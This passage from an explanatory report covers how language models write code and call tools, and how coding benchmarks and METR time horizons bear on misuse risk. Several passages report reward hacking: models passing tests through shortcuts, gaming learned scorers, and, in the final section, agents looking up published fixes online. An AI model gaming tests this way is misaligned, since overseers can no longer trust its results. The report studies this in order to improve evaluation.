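# How well language models write code and use software interfaces, and what this means for assessing misuse risk

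## How language models write programs and operate other software

A language model is a neural network that computes which text is likely to follow a given text. Programs are text too, so it can also write software. Since about 2021, developers have used such models first to complete single functions, then to repair large codebases and operate other programs with little supervision. Researchers measure this ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring. The scores are relevant to misuse, the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, because a model that writes and runs programs for an engineer can do the same for someone who intends harm. How well a score indicates that risk depends on how the model works and what the score measures.

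### From predicted text to working code

A model handles text as tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's account of the company's coding software, describes how software converts the user's text into tokens, the model produces new tokens one after another, and software converts those back into text. The process is the same for code as for other text. If a model trained on enough code is given the first line of a function and a sentence explaining its purpose, a likely continuation is a function body that fulfills that purpose.

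Training on code greatly improves a model's ability to write programs. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, trained a model called Codex on 159 gigabytes of code in the programming language Python, taken from public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. On a set of short programming problems, Codex solved 28.8% at the first attempt, while the general-purpose GPT-3 solved none. Later models have trained on far more code. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a model trained on 370 programming languages. Its training data included about 600 billion tokens of whole projects, so that the model could learn how one file depends on another.

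Training on prediction alone favours code that resembles what people write, but a wrong program can differ from a right one by a single character. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts, a program scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Code suits this method unusually well because a computer can run the result and check it, whereas no comparable program can tell a good essay from a bad one. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek ran answers to programming-contest problems against prepared test cases and used the results as the reward. It chose not to have a second neural network score these tasks because it had observed that, in large-scale training, a model finds ways to get high scores from such a network without solving the problem.

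Automatic checking also makes training tasks easy to produce. The Qwen Team put bugs into working projects and kept a bug only if the existing tests failed with it and passed again once it was removed. This produced about 800,000 tasks without anyone marking them, according to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*.

Tests only approximate what the user wants. They can miss errors if they cover too little, and they can reject correct code if they require details nobody asked for. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) adds that training widens the gap, because a stronger model finds more ways to pass without solving the problem. In the team's experiments on three sets of repair tasks, filtering out poor tasks and monitoring how the model reached its answers cut the share of tasks passed through such shortcuts from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share solved without them rose from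 40.22% to 60.53%.

A stricter check is a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification on every possible input. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, and Amazon's cloud division, used a proof checker to set the reward during training, with partial credit for each part of the proof the checker accepted. On DafnyBench, a benchmark of such proofs, the success rate on tasks kept out of training rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. The specification can still leave out something the user cared about.

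### One tool call, step by step

A model that only produces text cannot look up today's weather on its own. It needs an application programming interface (API), a defined way for one program to request data or actions from another. It also needs a scaffold, the software around the model that supplies tools, instructions and memory and carries out the model's requests. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* uses a question about the weather in Paris as its example.

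The developer first describes the interface. The description has a name, for example get_weather, a sentence explaining that the function retrieves the current weather for a location, and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs. One version of the schema lists a city and country, and a unit that must be Celsius or Fahrenheit. The scaffold sends all this to the model with the user's question. The description becomes part of the model's input text, so its wording matters, and OpenAI advises developers to ask whether an intern could use the function correctly given only the description.

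The model then produces a tool call, which is a structured request that names get_weather and gives Paris as the location. The call is only text in a format that other software can parse, and nothing happens outside the model until the scaffold reads it and runs the matching code. The scaffold receives a result, say 25 degrees Celsius, and links it to the request with an identifier. It then sends the model the whole record so far, including the description, the question, the request and the result. The model uses this longer text to produce its next output, which may be a sentence telling the user that it is 25 degrees in Paris, or another tool call if, for instance, the user had also asked about Bogotá.

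Each of these steps can go wrong, and a badly formed request is useless even if the model chose a sensible action. During training, the Qwen Team therefore penalised the exact tokens that made up an invalid call.

A model affects the outside world only through the scaffold or a service that the scaffold contacts. Developers can therefore program these to refuse requests, ask the user for permission, or confine commands to certain folders. These controls apply only where someone has built them. For example, Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding program for the command line, restricts its own command-running tool in this way, but Bolin points out that the restriction does not cover tools provided by outside servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

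### Repeating the call makes an agent

If the weather service is replaced with a tool that runs commands on a computer, the model can use the same exchange to do software work. An agent is a model run in a loop: it acts, sees the result and decides what to do next. A coding agent asked to fix a bug might search the project for the relevant file, read it, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and change the line again. The first attempt doesn't have to be right, because the computer's reply is added to the text the model uses to produce the next one.

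The loop stops when the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool call. That message may say that the work is done, but the loop doesn't check this. Any check has to come from tests, the scaffold or the user.

Codex sends the full history back to the model at every step, so the input keeps growing. Each model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls on a single request may exceed it. Bolin explains that when the history passes a set size, Codex replaces it with a shorter version that represents what has happened so far. Models also learn to use longer loops. As reinforcement learning went on, the average number of steps the Qwen Team's agent took on a task rose from 50 to 130.

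### What the Model Context Protocol standardises

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems such as databases, search engines and file stores, so that tools don't have to be described differently for each application. Its documentation compares it to a USB-C port, which lets many devices use the same plug. The application that contains the model is the host, a connector inside it is the client, and the program that provides the tools is the server.

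MCP specifies the format of messages between client and server. The client requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, description and input schema. The example in the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification is again a get_weather tool. To use the tool, the client sends its name and the chosen inputs, and the server returns a result or an error in a prescribed format. Since the July 2026 version, each request must include all the information needed to process it, so the server doesn't need to retain information from earlier requests.

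The model and the scaffold still choose which tool to use, and much of the responsibility for safety stays with them. Programs may state their name and version in each message, but Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that nothing verifies these statements and that they should not be used for security decisions. The protocol's advantage is that a server written once can be used from any application that follows the standard. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits, four times the level at the start of the year. Downloads include automated installations, so the figure is better evidence of growth than of the number of users.

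### Grading single functions

Early evaluations often scored generated code by how much its text overlapped with a reference answer. Chen and colleagues found that this works badly because there are many correct ways to write the same function, and incorrect programs often had a higher overlap than correct ones. They instead ran the code against tests. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 short Python problems, each with a description of the function and an average of 7.7 tests. One problem is to write a function that adds one to every number in a list. A solution counts as correct if it passes all of the problem's tests, and the pass rate is the share of problems solved. The team wrote the problems by hand because GitHub, the source of the training data, already held solutions to many published ones. The presence of test material in training data is called contamination.

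HumanEval is now of historical interest, but its scoring formula remains in use. A model's output has an element of chance, so the same problem can yield a correct program on one attempt and a faulty one on the next. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. To estimate it, an evaluator generates n attempts at a problem, counts the number c that pass, and calculates

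pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that a random selection of k attempts contains only failures. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

Suppose that 3 of 10 attempts pass. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 7/10, or 30%. For k = 5 there are 252 ways to choose five attempts and 21 ways to choose five from the seven failures, so the result is 1 − 21/252, about 92%. (Raising the 70% failure rate to the fifth power looks like a shortcut, but it gives 83%, and Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is biased.)

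The same model thus scores 30% or 92% on the same problem, but the higher score is useful only to someone who can recognise a working program by running tests, reading the code, or seeing that the task has plainly succeeded. Without such a check, having five programs of which one probably works is not much better than having one. Chen and colleagues tested a version of Codex that solved 37.7% of problems in a single attempt. With 100 attempts per problem and tests to choose among them, it solved 77.5%. When the attempt was chosen by the probability the model assigned to its text, the figure was 44.5%. A high pass@k also does not mean that the model succeeds every time, as unattended work requires.

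### Grading repairs to whole projects

Most programming happens inside large existing projects. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark *SWE-bench* from records of such work. On GitHub, users report problems as "issues" and programmers propose code changes as "pull requests". The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests.

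The team split each remaining pull request into the repair and the new tests. They restored the project to its state before the repair, added the tests and ran them, then applied the repair and ran the tests again. They kept a case only if the software installed and ran and at least one test changed from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

The model receives the text of the issue and the old code, but not the tests. On average, the issue is 195 words long and the project has 438,000 lines, of which the human programmer's repair changed about 33, so finding the right place to edit is a large part of the work. One task, from the website-building toolkit Django, is to keep the login function from querying the database when no username is given. The programmer's repair makes the function stop early in that case.

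Grading uses two groups of tests. Tests in the first group failed before the human repair and passed after it, so they show whether the model has fixed the reported problem. Tests in the second group passed both before and after, so they show whether the model has broken anything that used to work. A typical task has one test of the first kind and 51 of the second. All must pass, and *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) states that a partial fix counts the same as no fix.

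The best model in the main 2023 experiment, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. It had to write each repair in a single attempt from a selection of files, without running any code. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers per task, and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the best score on that set was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which also reports that the set has faulty tests and contamination. The two percentages come from different sets of tasks and different ways of running the model, so the difference between them does not reflect model improvement alone.

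A model's score on the same tasks can change with its scaffold, the software used to run it. In the Qwen Team's tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 76.0% of SWE-bench Verified in one scaffold and 68.4% in another. A published score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and a low score may reflect weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to draw out the model's full ability.

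### Ability, uplift and harm

OpenAI tracks autonomous coding ability as part of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks from its models. But a coding score is direct evidence on only one of the questions such a policy has to answer, which is what the model can do on given tasks with a given scaffold and number of attempts.

Uplift is how much more someone achieves with the model than with the other means available, such as search engines, existing software, hired help or another model. For example, a model may be able to write a short program that collects prices from a thousand web pages, and get it right every time. A professional who could have written the program in half an hour saves half an hour. For someone who has never programmed, the uplift may be the whole program, provided they can say what is needed, get the result to run and notice if the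 prices are wrong. The model's benchmark score is the same in both cases, so measuring uplift requires comparing people who have the model with similar people who do not.

For harm to occur, someone must also intend it, the program must be a part of their plan that was holding them back, and the attempt must get past the target's defences. The damage then depends on how many people the attempt reaches and how quickly someone can stop it. Even a large uplift produces little harm if the plan fails for lack of money or access, but a small saving of time per attempt can produce a lot if it lets an already capable group make many more attempts. Pass rates don't measure these factors, so the evidence has to come from incidents and the state of defences.

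## The case that models already write effective code

OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person three or four minutes. By November 2026, the company's GPT-6 Astra could complete about half of those that take a skilled person roughly a working week. Both measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. These measurements and several large programs that engineers built with models in 2026 are the strongest evidence that models already write effective code.

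METR's measure avoids two weaknesses of ordinary pass rates. A pass rate, such as a score on SWE-bench Verified, gives the share of tasks solved but not how hard they were. It also stops separating the best models once they all score near the top, which is called saturation. METR rates tasks by how long they take humans, so models from 2019 and 2026 can appear on the same chart.

### Timing people on the same tasks

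*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, at which a fitted curve predicts that a model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. The team began with 170 tasks. Sixty-six of them take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names. Another 97, from the HCAST collection, cover programming, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and take between a minute and about 30 hours. The other seven are research problems in machine learning, which the team counted as eight hours each.

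For example, finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a Python script that converts data between two formats takes 56 minutes when the programmer has to infer the rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing new code for a graphics processor.

METR timed the longer tasks by having professionals do them. These people had about five years of relevant experience on average and worked in the same software environment as the models while METR recorded their screens. On the HCAST tasks, they earned bonuses for finishing and for finishing fast. METR's own staff timed the shortest tasks. A task's length is generally the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives a single slow person less weight than an ordinary average would. For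 example, attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR had human timings for 148 tasks and estimated the length of 21 others from information such as staff test runs and the times for similar tasks.

Models generally succeeded less often on tasks that take people longer. The logarithm of human completion time accounted for about 83% of the variation in the models' average success rates. It is therefore reasonable to describe a model's ability in hours, even though different parts of a task may be difficult for a model and for a person.

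### From six runs to one number

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. Staff first try the model on a small set of development tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it and fix faults unrelated to its ability. They then run it six times on each task in a separate test set (the 2025 paper used about eight runs), with a limit on time and tokens. Each run counts as a success or a failure. Where a task has a continuous score, such as the speed of a program, the pass mark is the level of human performance. Reviewers also check suspicious runs, in case the model satisfied the scoring program without doing the task.

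METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns task length into a probability of success:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, doubling t changes the exponent by the same amount whether the task goes from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty.

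Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, or five hours and twenty minutes, in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the revised set of results from January 2026. With an illustrative slope of β = 0.6 per doubling of task length, the curve gives these predictions:

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 86% |
| 80 minutes | 77% |
| 160 minutes | 65% |
| 320 minutes | 50% |
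| 640 minutes | 35% |
| 1,280 minutes | 23% |

The 80% horizon comes from solving the same formula with p = 0.8. The exponent's magnitude must then be ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Dividing that by 0.6 puts the 80% horizon 2.31 doublings below 320 minutes, at about 65 minutes. The two horizons differ by a factor of about five, which matches what Kwa and colleagues found across models in 2025.

Requiring higher reliability shortens the tasks far more. On the same illustrative curve, 99% success would require tasks of about a minute and a half. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

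The 320-minute estimate has a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. To calculate it, METR repeatedly draws random samples of task groups, tasks and runs, refits the curve each time and records how much the horizon changes. With the slope held at 0.6, the interval for the 80% horizon would be about 34 to 147 minutes. Much of this error affects all models alike. If the suite contains easy tasks, for example, every horizon comes out too long. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the growth rate than in any one model's horizon.

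The 50% horizon comes from a single curve fitted to tasks of all lengths, so it can also be a poor guide to performance on tasks near the horizon itself. The critique *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 paper, succeeded on almost 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours. Its 50% horizon was still 59 minutes, because it solved no tasks of two to four hours and the curve had to fit both results.

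### What the hours refer to

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long an agent can work before it breaks down. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. The horizon also depends on the length of each task rather than the total amount of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, since a thousand people could divide them up.

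METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. Most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do anyone's working day, though it is also often misread that way. The horizon is based on how long the tasks take a capable newcomer. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers of METR's own software to fix the same problems. A repair that takes a maintainer 20 minutes could therefore count as anything from an hour and 40 minutes to six hours. The models' results agreed with the contractors' times, so someone who already knows a project gains less from a model than they would expect from its horizon.

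When assessing misuse risk, it is often most relevant to compare a model with a newcomer. Without a model, a person who wants a program for a harmful purpose and can't write it would have to learn how or find someone willing to do the work. A model with a long time horizon could replace more of that labour, but only for the parts of a plan that resemble METR's tasks.

The 50% is also an average over tasks with very different success rates. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts therefore help less than the average implies. If each attempt at a task in the mixed group has an even chance of success, one attempt per task solves half of all the tasks, and five attempts solve about 66%. Five attempts would solve 97% if every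 task had an even chance on every attempt.

### From an hour to a working week

The 2025 paper covered 13 models released since 2019. In that period the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months (212 days, with a confidence interval of 171 to 249 days). The 80% horizon was much shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, so the growth did not come only from occasional lucky successes on long tasks.

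Part of the improvement came from better use of the agent loop. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and found that 12 had failed because the model kept repeating an action that didn't work. Only two of 32 failed runs by o1, a later OpenAI model, failed this way. An agent that changes its approach after an error message can complete many more steps of a long task.

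By early 2026 the original suite had too few hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks used in the calculation had taken contractors eight hours or less. *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring was wrong or a model could pass without doing the work.

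The new suite raised the estimates for newer models and lowered them for older ones. GPT-5 went from 138 to 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 to 320, while two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. These changes shortened the doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR had already measured most of the models, so some of the apparent acceleration came from the choice of tasks, as METR acknowledges. For the whole period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at about 196 days.

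Even the larger suite was barely hard enough to measure the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
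| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The first five rows are the January 2026 figures. In March, METR corrected a calculation error that had affected its measurements, so later figures for the same models may differ.

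The interval from 5.3 to 66 hours is too wide to establish the exact horizon, and Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. The raw results are more informative. Of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Someone who can recognise a working program and pay for repeated attempts could therefore get results on 14 of the tasks, but could depend on a single run for only four.

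In January Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she expected more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. In May METR warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), addressed that limit. The new suite has more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives the main results. GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task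 that models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

These figures are consistent with the earlier ones. A 40-hour week is 7.5 times Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, or just under three doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that growth would take between ten and eleven months, and the November update came a year after that model's release. Progress has also been faster than the 2025 paper forecast. The paper's trend reached a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months from 40 hours, it would reach 167 hours in the middle of 2027, but only if growth continues at the same rate on tasks of the same kind.

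### How much depends on the human times

Longer tasks are less likely to have been timed with people. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January 2026 suite, and the times in the November suite are mostly estimates, Faisal reports. Paying several experts to spend a week each on the same task is expensive, and some of the experts will fail. The claim that models can do an hour's work therefore rests on much better measurements than the claim that they can do a week's.

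*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data to test two simplifications in the original method, which treats each human time as exactly known and ignores failed human attempts. Including the failures increases the estimated task lengths, which raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

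A strong point in favour of the trend is that errors in the estimated horizon translate into short delays. If the true horizon of GPT-6 Astra were about 17 hours, 2.3 times shorter than a 40-hour week, models would reach 40 hours a little over four months later at a doubling time of 3.6 months. Even a tenfold error would delay this by only about a year.

The argument works only if the error is about the same at every task length. It might not be, because METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test. These people would have finished faster than a typical professional, so the long tasks would count as shorter than they should and the measured growth would be too slow. Estimated times would have the opposite effect if they were too long, and they are concentrated among the longest tasks, where the newest models get their scores.

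A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose almost as METR assumes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

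Fithian's finding weakens the case for the early part of the curve but supports the later part. GPT-4 began near the bottom of the flat stretch and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above it, so the curve overstates some of the improvement between 2023 and early 2025. The rise from one hour to five, in nine months of 2025, was entirely within the range where longer tasks are harder for models.

### Work that a program can't check

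METR's November update also included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who scored the designs and found none of them useful. Claude Opus 5.5 still reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below" it. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks show a weakness, but there are too few of them to measure how quickly it is shrinking.

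The likely cause is that reinforcement learning depends on automatic scoring, which isn't available for a research plan. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found that the metrics showing acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. A fast-growing horizon on such tasks is therefore weak evidence of equal growth elsewhere. OpenAI reports that models perform worse on work its own employees assign than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026) uses company data of this kind in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that the chart badly overstates practical ability.

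Programming itself contains both kinds of work. In the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks out of 16, with one point for each feature that makes real work messy, such as a novel situation or a limited resource that can run out. After adjusting for task length, each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. But models improved as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates in both halves rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and the paper's latest models. The average task scored 3.2 points and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The parallel improvement is therefore encouraging for moderately messy programming, but there is no data for the messiest work.

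### Programs of several hundred thousand lines

Finished software provides evidence that doesn't depend on estimates of how long tasks take people or on METR's choice of tasks. By March 2026, according to Cotra, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, and had converted a large game to run on a different system. Each project would have taken a person many weeks or months. The results had flaws, but they were better than the agents' measured time horizons suggested.

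Larger projects followed. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines and the move took 11 days, an average of almost 49,000 lines a day. Claude wrote the code while one engineer supervised it. Nobody could read code carefully at that speed, so the engineer had to rely largely on automatic checks to trust the result.

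GitHub's rewrite of the software behind its Copilot agent took longer and involved more human work. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, in the newsletter Engineer's Codex (November 2026), reports that the project produced over 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer directed most of the work, with support from a team. The engineer put the cost of the AI at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, excluding salaries, and thought that a whole team would once have needed one or two years.

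Both projects suited the models unusually well. In each case a program already existed, so engineers could use it to work out most of what the new one should do and run the two side by side to find differences. The experts in charge could also tell a serious fault from a harmless one. People chose to write about these successes, and there is no count of similar attempts that failed, so the two projects don't give a success rate. They show that a skilled engineer with a model can now do work that used to need a team, but not how far a beginner would get.

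Cotra argues that a model with a horizon of hours or days can contribute to a project that takes months, because long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Fixing a single failing test is hard to divide because each action depends on the one before. But a month's work on an online shop can be split into parts, such as a checkout page and an inventory system, that different people build at the same time. If most large programs are collections of tasks that take a few weeks at most, a model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size, with some agents assigning the work and others carrying it out.

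Cotra doubts that this will work completely. People on a team rely on an understanding of the whole project that they never write down. Dividing a six-month project precisely enough that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap to run and can sustain tedious work, so they can keep far more detailed records than any human team would, which could make up for some of the understanding they lack. In the Bun and GitHub projects, engineers still set the overall direction.

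## The case that coding scores overstate ability

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation within the year. Both times, its reviewers had found many tasks whose tests did not reliably separate correct repairs from incorrect ones. Other researchers have caught models passing by looking up the answer, and have found that much of the code that passes is insecure or unacceptable to the software's maintainers. Some of these faults make scores too high and others make them too low, so they don't simply invalidate the evidence that models write effective code.

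### Tests that reject correct repairs

The programmers who wrote the tests in SWE-bench Verified each had one particular repair in mind, so the tests can fail a correct repair that handles some details differently. OpenAI looked for such faults in the 138 of 500 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

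One of the 82 comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of a program's structure. The issue is a request for the diagrams to take account of type hints, which are notes stating what kind of value a variable holds. The original repair includes a new function called get_annotation. That name does not appear in the issue, but the tests load the function by name before they check anything else. If a model handles every type hint correctly but calls its function read_hint, the tests stop with an error and the repair fails.

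In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required unstated details of this kind. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description left out. For example, a programmer working on the mathematics library SymPy fixed three problems in a single change, but the benchmark task describes only one of them. Models often fixed that one but failed the tests for the other two.

Faults like these lower the score of a model that works only from the description. If the 82 tasks are nearly impossible without inside knowledge, such a model can score at most about 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which put it near that limit. Slower progress on the benchmark therefore did not necessarily mean slower progress in programming.

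Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. OpenAI found 82 faulty tasks, so the share is at least 16.4%. Epoch AI's estimate was lower partly because maintainers had accepted the original repair for every task. This is good evidence that the original repairs work, but it doesn't show that the tests would accept other correct repairs, which is what OpenAI's engineers examined.

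### Repairs that models remember

A model can pass a test with an unstated requirement if it guesses the requirement or has already seen the answer. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's staff considered almost impossible. One task, from Django, had tests that required a setting called edit_only, which wasn't mentioned in the issue. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had probably added this setting around version 4.1. That information came from its training data and revealed what the hidden tests would check.

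OpenAI then looked for contamination in models from three companies. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task over 15 turns, while another model graded how much specific detail they gave. OpenAI excluded cases in which GPT-5 had revealed too much, and staff read the strongest examples. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for the task about Django's login function. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced the fix down to the line numbers.

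OpenAI doesn't say for how many of the 500 tasks this worked, so the effect on scores is unknown, but it did find that models were more likely to pass tasks that were in their training data. Contamination also makes the faulty tests more misleading. If a test requires a function name that the task doesn't state, a capable model that writes its own fix fails, while a weaker model that has memorized the original fix passes. A difference of a few points between two models may only reflect how much of the benchmark was in each one's training data.

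### How much of the SWE-bench Pro score survives

Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro to be harder and to resist contamination. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 solved about 23% of its tasks at launch in September 2025, compared with more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, chose SWE-bench Pro to track progress on its public dashboard. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a public set of 731 tasks in four programming languages, compared with one language in SWE-bench Verified.

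The best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 to be broken. Separately, five engineers examined each flagged task, and their review found 249 to be broken. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the benchmark was broken.

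Many of the faults were familiar. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the book catalogue OpenLibrary in which the instructions call for one space and the hidden test expects two. But the reviewers also found tests that check too little, so an incomplete repair passes. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, or about 69, the engineers named this fault more often than any other. The agents' figure was 4.1%, or about 30 tasks.

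The 80.3% score amounts to 587 passes on 731 tasks. If 249 of those tasks are broken, between 105 and 249 of the passes were on broken tasks. The lower figure assumes the model passed all 482 sound tasks. The higher figure assumes it passed every broken task, which leaves 338 passes on sound tasks, a 70% pass rate on the sound tasks.

| | Engineers' count | Agents' and researcher's count |
|---|---|---|
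| Broken tasks | 249 | 200 |
| Sound tasks | 482 | 531 |
| Fewest passes on broken tasks | 105 | 56 |
| Fewest passes on sound tasks | 338 (70%) | 387 (73%) |

The same method gives an upper limit on the pass rate for sound tasks at launch. The best model then scored 23.3%, or 170 passes. If all 170 were on sound tasks, it passed 35% of the sound tasks by the engineers' count. The pass rate on sound tasks therefore at least doubled in eight months. This assumes that the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag are sound, although nobody reviewed them as closely as the flagged ones.

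The model passed 105 of the 249 broken tasks, but lenient tests were the main fault in only about 69. At least about 36 passes must therefore have come on tasks whose main fault makes passing harder, such as an unstated requirement or a misleading description. The model may have inferred the requirement from the surrounding code or found the answer during the run. It may also have remembered the answer, although OpenAI found less contamination than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

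### Looking up the answer

SWE-bench tasks are bugs that have already been fixed, and the official fixes are often on the public web. An agent that finds the fix can pass without working out a repair. This is a form of reward hacking, or test gaming, in which a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended work.

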